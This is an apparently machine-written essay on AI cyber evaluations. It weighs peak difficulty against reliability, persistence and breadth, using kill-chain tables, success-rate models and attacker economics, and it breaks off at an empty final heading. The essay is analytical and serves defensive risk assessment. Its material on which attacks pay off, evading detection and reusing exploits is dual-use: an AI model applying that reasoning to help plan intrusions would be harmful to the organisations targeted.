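# Peak difficulty, persistence and reliability in AI cyber evaluations

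## What cyber evaluations test, and what they may miss

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI system can attack computers. Developers run them before releasing a model, often with help from outside firms, and the British government runs its own through the AI Security Institute (AISI). The results influence which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse.

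The most prominent result of a cyber evaluation is often the hardest challenge the model solved. To do damage, an attacker also has to find suitable targets, keep working for hours or days, recover when something fails, and succeed often enough to make the effort worthwhile. A model could be excellent at hard challenges and poor at all of these other tasks, and some researchers think evaluations give them too little weight.

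### Puzzles, simulated networks and budgets

Testers usually examine an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model issues a command, reads the output, chooses the next command, and continues until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. In the usual set-up, which Yan describes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a vulnerable system runs inside sealed software containers, the agent has tools such as a command line and a debugger, and a grader checks the outcome. Testers can vary the difficulty by changing how much they reveal. The task is easier if the agent receives a description of the flaw along with the program's code. With only the code, it has to find the flaw itself, as an attacker would with a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it).

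The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that a player solves by breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defends carefully chosen CTFs as a useful proxy for real attacks, because they can include flaws from real software and a series of them can imitate a longer attack. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues are more skeptical in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. They point out that CTF authors deliberately make their targets vulnerable and leave hints, which real networks rarely offer, and that published solutions can end up in a model's training data.

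A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. One range from AISI, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalize an agent for setting off alerts, which makes The Last Ones easier to attack than a well-defended company. Ranges are also harder to find than puzzles. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentCyberRange* that public benchmarks mostly tested isolated skills and that researchers had limited access to open, reproducible ranges with several machines.

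Every test also limits effort. A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a budget of 50 million tokens cost around $10 per attempt on average. Budgets keep tests affordable and comparable, but too small a budget can make a capable model look weak.

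### The seven stages of an attack

Security professionals often divide an attack into seven stages. This scheme, called the Cyber Kill Chain, comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense company Lockheed Martin. The table follows an imaginary gang that wants to extort money from a chain of dental clinics. The last column gives real examples of people trying to use AI at each stage, taken from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). Their list draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and treats delivery and exploitation as one entry.

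| Stage | What the gang does | A recorded use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns who works at the clinics and what software they run | Researching a target's infrastructure |
| Weaponization | Prepares a malicious file that looks like a supplier's invoice | Adding encryption to malware |
| Delivery | Emails the file to a clerk | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive |
| Exploitation | Runs its code through a software flaw when the clerk opens the file | Researching flaws in a remote-management protocol |
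| Installation | Leaves a hidden way back in that survives a restart | Deploying a malicious email add-in |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the clerk's computer from outside | Writing code to read a computer's logs remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Copies patient records, locks the booking system and demands payment | Picking out sensitive documents in large data stores |

The clerk's computer is unlikely to hold everything the gang wants. The gang will probably have to move from machine to machine inside the network before it can lock the booking system. Security professionals call this lateral movement, and a puzzle with a single target machine can't test it.

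Missotten and colleagues mapped six benchmarks onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior, to see how far they cover the later part of an attack. Lateral movement never made up more than 11% of a benchmark's tasks, and two of the six had none. Missotten and colleagues contrast this with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their operational time on lateral movement. That estimate comes from a security vendor's 2016 white paper that is no longer online, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the gap in coverage does not depend on it.

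### Five properties of an attacker

Peak difficulty is the hardest task a model has solved at least once under test conditions, regardless of how many other attempts failed.

Reliability is how often a model succeeds when it repeats the same task or attempts similar ones. It can be much lower than the share of tasks the model solves at least once. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 long attack scenarios, run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The model solved seven scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%.

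A model that can solve a hard challenge may still lack breadth, which is the range of different targets and attack stages it can handle. When Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 private challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early Google model, it solved one of the 12 hard challenges but failed four of the eight easy ones. A report of only its peak difficulty would have rated it at the hard level.

Persistence is the ability to keep working productively over a long task. Error recovery is noticing that a step has failed and repairing it or changing approach. The two usually support each other, but an agent can work for a whole day and spend most of it on an approach that stopped making sense in the first hour.

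In security, "persistence" also means keeping access to a system after breaking in, which is more plainly called foothold maintenance. In the dental example, it is the hidden way back in that survives a restart. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a more elaborate case, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, in which the attacker installs two such mechanisms on one computer so that defenders cannot easily remove its access. An agent may secure a foothold with a single well-chosen command, or work for days without securing one, so a score for foothold maintenance is weak evidence of the ability to keep working at a task, and vice versa. Rodriguez and colleagues mean foothold maintenance when they list "persistence" among the under-researched phases of an attack.

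### Three claims to test separately

The complaint that evaluations put too much weight on peak difficulty combines three claims:

1. Evaluations mainly report peak difficulty.
2. Real harm depends more on breadth, persistence, error recovery and reliability.
3. Peak difficulty and the other properties diverge enough for a peak score to mislead.

Evidence for any one of peak difficulty, persistence and reliability is not evidence for the other two. Reporting little besides peak difficulty might do no harm if the models that solved the hardest tasks were also the most reliable.

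Evaluations differ in what they report, and some evaluators explicitly define capability as a peak. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a set of tests on real phones, databases and other systems, states that "a model's capability is the highest difficulty level it can reach". OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability also emphasizes peak difficulty. A model meets it if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. The threshold includes some breadth and persistence, since it requires many systems or a complete attack, but it does not specify how often the model must succeed.

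Scales of difficulty can have the same slant. SOLVE+ is Irregular's method for rating how hard an attack scenario is. For each step, evaluators rate five skills, mostly between 0 and 10, and combine the ratings c₁ to c₅ with the formula

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4).

The exponentials let the highest rating dominate. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2 overall. Irregular combines the steps of a scenario in the same way, so a scenario with ten steps at 3.0 scores about 5.3, less than one with a single step at 6.0. Planning and orchestration can then add as many as two points to the total. The formula describes the test, not the model's performance, and Irregular publishes the step-by-step scores along with the total. Even so, ranking scenarios by the total tends to put one very hard step above a long series of moderate ones.

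But evaluators often publish the averages critics want alongside the peaks, even where definitions and thresholds refer to the peak. In the sentence announcing that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had finished "The Last Ones", which no earlier model had done, AISI also gave its success rate of 3 in 10.

The claim about harm needs evidence from outside the test environment. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) start from the standard parts of a risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often it will happen, and how bad it will be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong and helps estimate how often it will happen. Frequency also depends on who the attackers are and whether they find the tool cheap, easy to use and able to get past defenses. For example, researchers had shown that language models write convincing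 phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was never what limited phishing, though they concede that slow adoption could also explain the figures. One year of data from so early a period is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the economic case more strongly: "AI agents do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers". The paper considers a criminal who wants as much money as possible from a large number of victims and does not care which ones. If another attempt costs almost nothing, a low success rate can still be profitable. This argument is about incentives and does not measure harm. Of the neglected properties, it makes breadth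 and low cost look very important and reliability against any one target less so, because this criminal can afford to fail most of the time.

It is easier to check whether peak difficulty diverges enough from persistence and reliability to be misleading, because this only requires several measures of the same model. The answer can change between model generations, and it has changed since the best-known version of the criticism appeared.

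### The "autonomy gap" of late 2025

By November 2025, recent models had mostly mastered Irregular's single-task challenges, including many of the hard ones. But Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that a new set of multi-step scenarios remained "fully unsolved" by every model Irregular had tried. Its *CyScenarioBench*, which followed in December, attributed the difference to the shortness of ordinary tasks. A short task gives errors no time to accumulate and has few strategic dead ends. A model may write code well and analyze a network well, then fail when it has to do one after the other and fix its own mistakes. Irregular concluded that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". That seems backwards, at least on this point, because a test that hides failures should make a model look more dangerous than it is.

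Five days later, Irregular named the pattern in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The firm first reported that top scores on Cybench, a widely used set of CTFs, had risen from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hard tasks, success had stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late fall. The firm then asked why, if models were that good, there had been no wave of large, fully automated break-ins.

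Irregular described an "autonomy gap" between solving a well-defined puzzle and operating in an open-ended, uncertain environment. Models were strong at individual tactical steps. They usually produced correct commands, read logs accurately and suggested sensible next moves. They were weaker at keeping to a coherent strategy over thousands of interactions, keeping track of state, and recovering from errors, which includes recognizing a dead end and switching to a more promising approach. Keeping track of state meant remembering the layout of the network, what the agent had already tried, and how the systems had responded. All of these weaknesses got worse as the chain of steps grew longer. Irregular cited a real intrusion campaign in which a model did much of the technical work while people chose the targets, made the key decisions and checked output that was sometimes wrong.

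Irregular's position was about the models of that time. The firm supplies scenario tests to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that simpler tests fall short. It also qualified its position, writing that newer models were beginning to close some of the gap and that it did not want to treat the limitations as stable security assumptions.

Later results justified the caution. In 2026 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's newer model had solved 9 of 10 long scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap between peak and average performance remained, but in about a year scenarios had gone from unsolved to solved more often than not. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of attempts at single tasks, against 51%. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew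 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that in December 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off.

That speed is also the main reason to keep testing at the peak. Later models may soon do routinely what a current model manages once, with great effort, and an evaluator who waits for reliable success will have little time left to prepare defenses. Irregular similarly says that an attack path that once needed Elite ability, the top difficulty band in its FrontierCyber tests, "can become routine" when the necessary techniques and tools appear. On this view, a peak score is a forecast of what may become routine, and even a good forecast can be a poor description of what the model would do to an ordinary company today.

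## How retries, long attacks and many targets change expected harm

The expected harm from a set of attacks is the number of attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the average loss when it does. If targets differ, it is safer to calculate this for each kind of target and add the results, because attackers may succeed mostly where there is little to lose. A peak score shows only that the chance of success is above zero for at least one hard task. Simple models with invented numbers can show when a chance above zero is enough to cause serious harm, but not how large the real numbers are.

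### Long chains of steps

If an attack has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole attack succeeds with probability sⁿ. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's range "The Last Ones", an agent that is 95% reliable per step would succeed 19% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable would succeed 52% of the time. A modest gain in step reliability can therefore make a long attack much more likely to succeed, which may partly explain why long scenarios went from unsolved to mostly solved so quickly.

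Error recovery can help even more. If the agent notices every failed step and gets one independent retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The 32-step attack then succeeds 92% of the time, even though the agent's first attempts are no more reliable.

That 92% depends heavily on the retries being independent. An agent that has misread a network's layout will probably pick the wrong machine, then pick it again on the retry. If retries fix only half of the failed steps, the attack succeeds 44% of the time. Dependence between steps can also help the attacker. If a crucial tool crashes at the start of 5% of runs, ruining every step, and nothing goes wrong in the other 95%, each step still has a 95% success rate, and so does the whole attack.

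Steps also differ in difficulty. If 30 of the 32 steps always worked and the other two each worked 20% of the time, the average step would succeed 95% of the time, but the attack would succeed only 4% of the time. Because the hard steps largely determine whether an attack like this succeeds, a test of peak difficulty would be more informative than a test of the average step.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

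Real tasks rarely divide into neat steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in time instead. The data came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, and recorded how long people took to do them. It summarized each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent has a 50% success rate.

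Ord hypothesized that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute of human work a task contains, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes and would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

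One explanation for a constant hazard is that a long task contains many subtasks, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In the same data, people's success rate fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. People may recover better, but Ord pointed out that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

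The hypothesis has since run into trouble. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the data:

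chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls when k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different model, which fits about as well and doesn't assume that the agent must survive a series of small dangers. The Bradley–Terry model, closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess, rates competitors so that a player with score A beats a player with score B with probability A/(A + B). Here the agent and the task are the two players and the task's length is its score, so a longer task is a stronger opponent.

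The table applies the simplest version of each model to an imaginary agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour.

| Length of task in human time | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 6% |

The models make similar predictions for short tasks but very different ones for long tasks. This difference matters a great deal for an attacker who can launch thousands of long intrusions, since either 3% of them or almost none might work. The models' predictions also differ at very high reliability, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

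None of these curves shows whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The agent would complete 47% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard based on that result would predict 22% for two-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 44%. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with task length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord's 2025 paper raised this possibility in a footnote.

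Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that no Weibull curve, and no curve of the type METR fits, can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard declines. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested a rising hazard, as would happen if errors compounded. That conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data set it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Longer tasks may also just be harder per minute. So there is currently little support for the claim that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a long task, or for any confident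 extrapolation from tasks lasting hours to intrusions lasting weeks.

### Trying the same thing again

An attacker who fails may be able to start over. Two measures describe what repetition does. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

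Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that pass@k and pass^k diverge widely by ten attempts. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10).

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents for shops and airlines. A shop wants every customer with the same request to get the same correct result. Code-generation tests already used pass@k, because it is often enough for one of several candidate programs to work. Both can be estimated from repeated runs of the same task. Among all possible groups of k runs, pass^k is the share in which every run succeeds, and pass@k is the share in which at least one does. With three successes in ten runs, for example, pass^2 is 7% and pass@2 is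 53%.

Peak difficulty is a kind of pass@k in which k is the number of attempts the tester happened to make. This makes peaks hard to compare, since a tester who makes more attempts will find a higher one. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die, in his example, lands on a chosen number 5% of the time, but the chance of getting that number at least once in 100 rolls, its pass@100, is 99.4%. Brooker accepts pass@k only for simple tasks where a reliable check can identify the successes and no person has to put up with the failures.

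Some attackers are in almost that position. A criminal who wants an exploit for a popular program can install a copy at home and let an agent attack it all week. The criminal can usually tell when an exploit works, and failed attempts alert nobody. For this attacker pass@k is a sensible measure, even if the task is far from simple. For an attacker with one chance, the relevant measure is pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Pass^k matters only when every attempt has to succeed, as it would for saboteurs who need to shut down five substations at the same moment. With a 90% success rate at each substation they would succeed 59% of the time, and with a 30% rate about once in 400 tries.

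*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It recommends pass@1 for "stateful" environments, where the adversary gets only one chance, and pass@k for "non-stateful" ones, which allow fresh attempts. It also found that agents did better when their prompts were refined between attempts than when they just tried again, so pass@k based on plain repetition can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

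But pass@k can also mislead in the other direction if someone calculates it from an average success rate. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of challenges on a single attempt. If it has a 30% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, ten attempts will solve about 97% of them. If it always solves the same three challenges in ten and never solves the rest, even a thousand attempts will solve only 30%. Yao and colleagues' results show that real agents can fall between these extremes. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If its chance had been the same on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row, but it managed about 25%, evidently because it was dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

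*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied the same effect for mathematics problems and for attempts to get around models' safety training. On any single problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures. In METR's data on longer tasks, repeated runs also tended to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

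Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that worms and botnets, which spread copies of the same attack automatically, typically "all fail or all succeed" against a given target. AI agents could vary their approach more, but copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same things. After a few failures, an attacker may do better to try a different company than to retry the same one.

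### When a failure can end the attack

Outside a test environment, a failed attempt may alert someone. Let d be the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for example because defenders notice and lock the attacker out. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance q of eventual success satisfies

q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q,

since the attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes notice and is back at the beginning. Solving for q gives

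q = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Success rate per attempt (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |

If nobody is watching, all three attackers in the table eventually get in, and reliability affects only how long it takes and how much it costs. If every failure ends the campaign, the attacker who succeeds 90% of the time is 18 times as likely to get in as the one who succeeds 5% of the time. AISI's range ignored alerts, so it tested agents under the conditions in the left-hand column. The formula favors the attacker in one respect, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success.

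Well-run networks have several layers of defense. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, models attackers who probe each defense until they break it and remember how they did it. In one example, attackers face 15 defenses. Each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. Lohn calculates that even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%.

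This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes every attacker has average luck. Some attackers will break a defense on the first or second try and so run little risk of detection. Applying the formula for q to each of the 15 defenses gives a single attacker about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through them all, so the chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is about 99%. Lohn's main conclusion still holds. With 30 defenses instead of 15, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds falls to about 0.02%, so a fairly small number of extra defenses can offset an enormous number of extra attackers. Extra defenses help less than this suggests if they fail together, as they might if one stolen administrator password opens several at once.

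Attackers also risk being discovered the longer they stay inside a network. In Lohn's second model, defenders discover intruders at a constant rate, which produces the same exponential decline as Ord's half-life. However, the risk of discovery accumulates with real time, while an agent's own mistakes accumulate with the amount of work in the task. If defenders find half of all intruders within ten hours, a person who needs 20 hours would escape discovery 25% of the time. An agent that did the same work in five hours would escape 71% of the time, even if it were no better at hiding. Agents can't speed up every part of an attack, since some parts are already about as fast as they can be and, as Lohn notes, attackers often go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts.

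### Many targets with unequal losses

Now suppose attackers try each of 1,000 organizations once. Most are weakly protected, and ten are hardened targets where a breach would be very expensive. Model A can sometimes break into the hardened targets but is unreliable against the rest. Model B is excellent against weakly protected targets but never breaks into hardened ones. The losses are in arbitrary units.

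| | 900 weak targets | 90 ordinary targets | 10 hardened targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per breach | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Model A: success rate | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Model A: expected breaches | 540 | 18 | 2 | 560 |
| Model A: expected damage | 540 | 180 | 2,000 | 2,720 |
| Model B: success rate | 95% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model B: expected breaches | 855 | 36 | 0 | 891 |
| Model B: expected damage | 855 | 360 | 0 | 1,215 |

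Model A does more than twice as much damage as Model B, although Model B breaches far more organizations. In this example, ranking the models by peak score would put them in the correct order of damage, while ranking them by average success rate would reverse that order. Model B would do more damage if each breach of a hardened target caused a loss of less than about 248 units.

Expected damage also doesn't show how much the damage varies from one occasion to the next. Model B's damage would be fairly steady. Model A has an 11% chance of breaching none of the ten hardened targets, assuming the attempts are independent, and it would then usually do less damage than Model B. Someone who watched Model A briefly could easily conclude that it was the lesser threat.

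So the dispute about peak difficulty is partly about how harm is distributed across breaches. If most of it comes from many small and medium breaches, evaluators should care most about reliability against ordinary targets, but if a few disasters account for most of it, peak difficulty deserves the attention it gets. Only data on actual losses can settle this question, and even then we may learn little about the rarest events.

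### What attackers can afford

Real attackers choose their targets, unlike those in the example, who tried every one. Most also have to make a profit. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the average gain from an attack, including failures, must exceed the average cost. Costs include finding suitable victims, breaking in and turning access into money.

Unreliable attackers therefore profit only above a certain success rate. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) is $1,000. The attacker makes money if a successful break-in brings in $2,000. At a success rate of 0.1%, the cost per success rises to $10,000 and the attacker loses money. The break-even rate is 0.5%.

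Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguishes scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing email, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, each victim takes separate work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open a bank account, although finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Attackers who work on each victim separately need targets worth much more than average. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that value must be visible and concentrated among a few people, which helps explain why most people never encounter most kinds of attack.

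AI could change this by making individual attention cheap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of an attack to a criminal as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. Suppose a criminal could make $2 from each of 10,000 users, and the exploit would cost $50,000 to develop. The attack would lose $30,000. If an AI agent cut the development cost to $5,000, the attack would earn $15,000. The agent would not need exceptional skill, because obscure programs are often poorly protected. It also would not need to be very reliable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempted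 exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

Herley's account also gives reasons to doubt that more break-ins would mean proportionately more harm. First, profitable victims are hard to find. If 1 target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find an observable feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Second, stolen money is hard to keep. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. Herley argues that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft far more than the supply of passwords did. An agent that stole twice as many passwords would not have helped thieves much, though one that could identify rich victims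 or recruit mules might have.

Some attackers don't need to make a profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on infrastructure that many AI systems share, which is valuable but well defended. A criminal would usually prefer easier targets, while a government preparing for a conflict might hardly care about the cost. The paper concludes that cost makes attacks on shared infrastructure less common but doesn't prevent the worst ones. If that is right, a long history of small, profit-driven attacks is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely, because those attackers had no reason to attempt one.

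### An exploit that works once can be copied

The best argument for measuring peaks is that a successful exploit can be saved and reused. If an agent writes a working exploit only once in 1,000 attempts, the attacker can keep it, and how reliably it works doesn't depend on how reliably the agent writes exploits. It might work on nearly every computer that runs the vulnerable software, and a cheaper model or a person with little skill might be able to use it.

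The costs also favor the attacker. At $20 per attempt, an exploit that takes 1,000 attempts costs about $20,000, or $2 per victim if it is used against 10,000 victims. Because the agent can search on the attacker's own copy of the software, defenders don't see the 999 failures. Someone who looked only at the average success rate of 0.1% might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

Healey's *Defense At Hyperscale Technologies And Policies For A Defensible Cyberspace* quotes the 1991 American report *Computers at Risk*, which warned that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability while the defender must develop countermeasures for all of them. Popular software makes this imbalance worse. Zhuo and colleagues note that analyzing a program and building an exploit takes about as much work however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on widely used software.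 Herley likewise suspects that criminals do most of their damage with attacks they can repeat.

This argument supports a peak score more strongly when the model earned it by finding a new exploit for widely used software, because attackers can copy the exploit. A puzzle's flag is useless outside the puzzle, although solving the puzzle may be evidence that the model could find such an exploit.

Defenders can also shorten the useful life of an exploit. Attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, as Herley notes, and once defenders understand the flaw they can begin to fix it. Some protections also make an exploit harder to reuse on other computers. Address space layout randomization, for instance, shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, so an exploit that worked on one computer may not work unchanged on the next.

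The later parts of an attack are harder to copy. Suppose a gang has an exploit for booking software that 10,000 dental clinics use, and it works at 9,000 of them. Each clinic has its own network, where the agent must complete ten more steps before the gang can demand a ransom. The gang can extort about 970 clinics if the agent completes each step 80% of the time, and about 5,400 if it completes each step 95% of the time.

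## Results from capture-the-flag suites

A capture-the-flag (CTF) suite is a collection of puzzles that an agent attempts one at a time. CTF suites are cheap to run and easy to grade, so they supply much of the evidence about how well AI systems can hack. Testers calculate headline scores from the results in several ways.

### How the suites work

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known public suite. It contains 40 professional-level tasks from four series of hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). For each task, the agent receives a short description, some files and a Linux machine it controls by typing commands. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

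Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They are more objective than expert ratings, but they probably understate how long a typical professional would need.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that nearly succeeded gets the same score as one that got nowhere, so Cybench also splits each task into smaller questions. In one task the agent has to get past a login page. The first question is which file reveals the password, and the last is what the flag is. In one run GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the flag, but failed to identify the file that contained the main flaw.

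Cybench is public, so its challenges can end up in the training data for new models. Irregular keeps its own challenges private to avoid this. It calls them Atomic Tasks because each is a self-contained test of a basic skill, and it sorts them by difficulty. A hard one might require the agent to combine several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented network protocol.

Some newer suites replace invented puzzles with flaws from real software. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce 1,507 known flaws (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, 2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory used PACEbench, which has 32 test environments, in the February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Seventeen of the environments consist of a single vulnerable machine. The rest add more machines, some of them harmless, or put a firewall in front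 of the target.

### What the headline numbers count

The original Cybench result was a measure of peak difficulty. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes and none that had taken longer. This peak was also a fair summary of what the models could do regularly, because most attempts at the shorter tasks succeeded and every attempt at a longer one failed.

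Later results are mostly success rates. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, gave agents three runs at each of 39 Cybench tasks and averaged the results, so a task solved in one of the three runs counted as a third of a success. Irregular averages success rates within each difficulty tier and across the leading models of the time, so the best model may have scored higher than the reported figure of about 60% for hard tasks in late 2025. Irregular did not publish the number of runs behind that figure.

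PACEbench reports pass@5, which is closer to a peak measure. An agent with a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would score 83% on pass@5, compared with an average success rate of 30%.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Anthropic for leaving out the cost of its CTF runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and objects that some challenges took up to 30 attempts. Running 30 attempts makes a result more trustworthy if the tester reports the average, and inflates it only if a single success counts as a solve.

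The claim that evaluations mainly report peak difficulty is largely wrong about CTF suites, or at least out of date. A more common weakness is reporting a single number, which hides how much results vary. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that benchmarks typically report one run or an average, and they recommend also publishing the variance and the worst case. The worst case matters most for a tool that defenders depend on. For an attacker, it would be more useful to know how many tasks the agent solves almost every time and how many it solves only occasionally, because that determines how much retrying can help.

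### Beam, an example from late 2026

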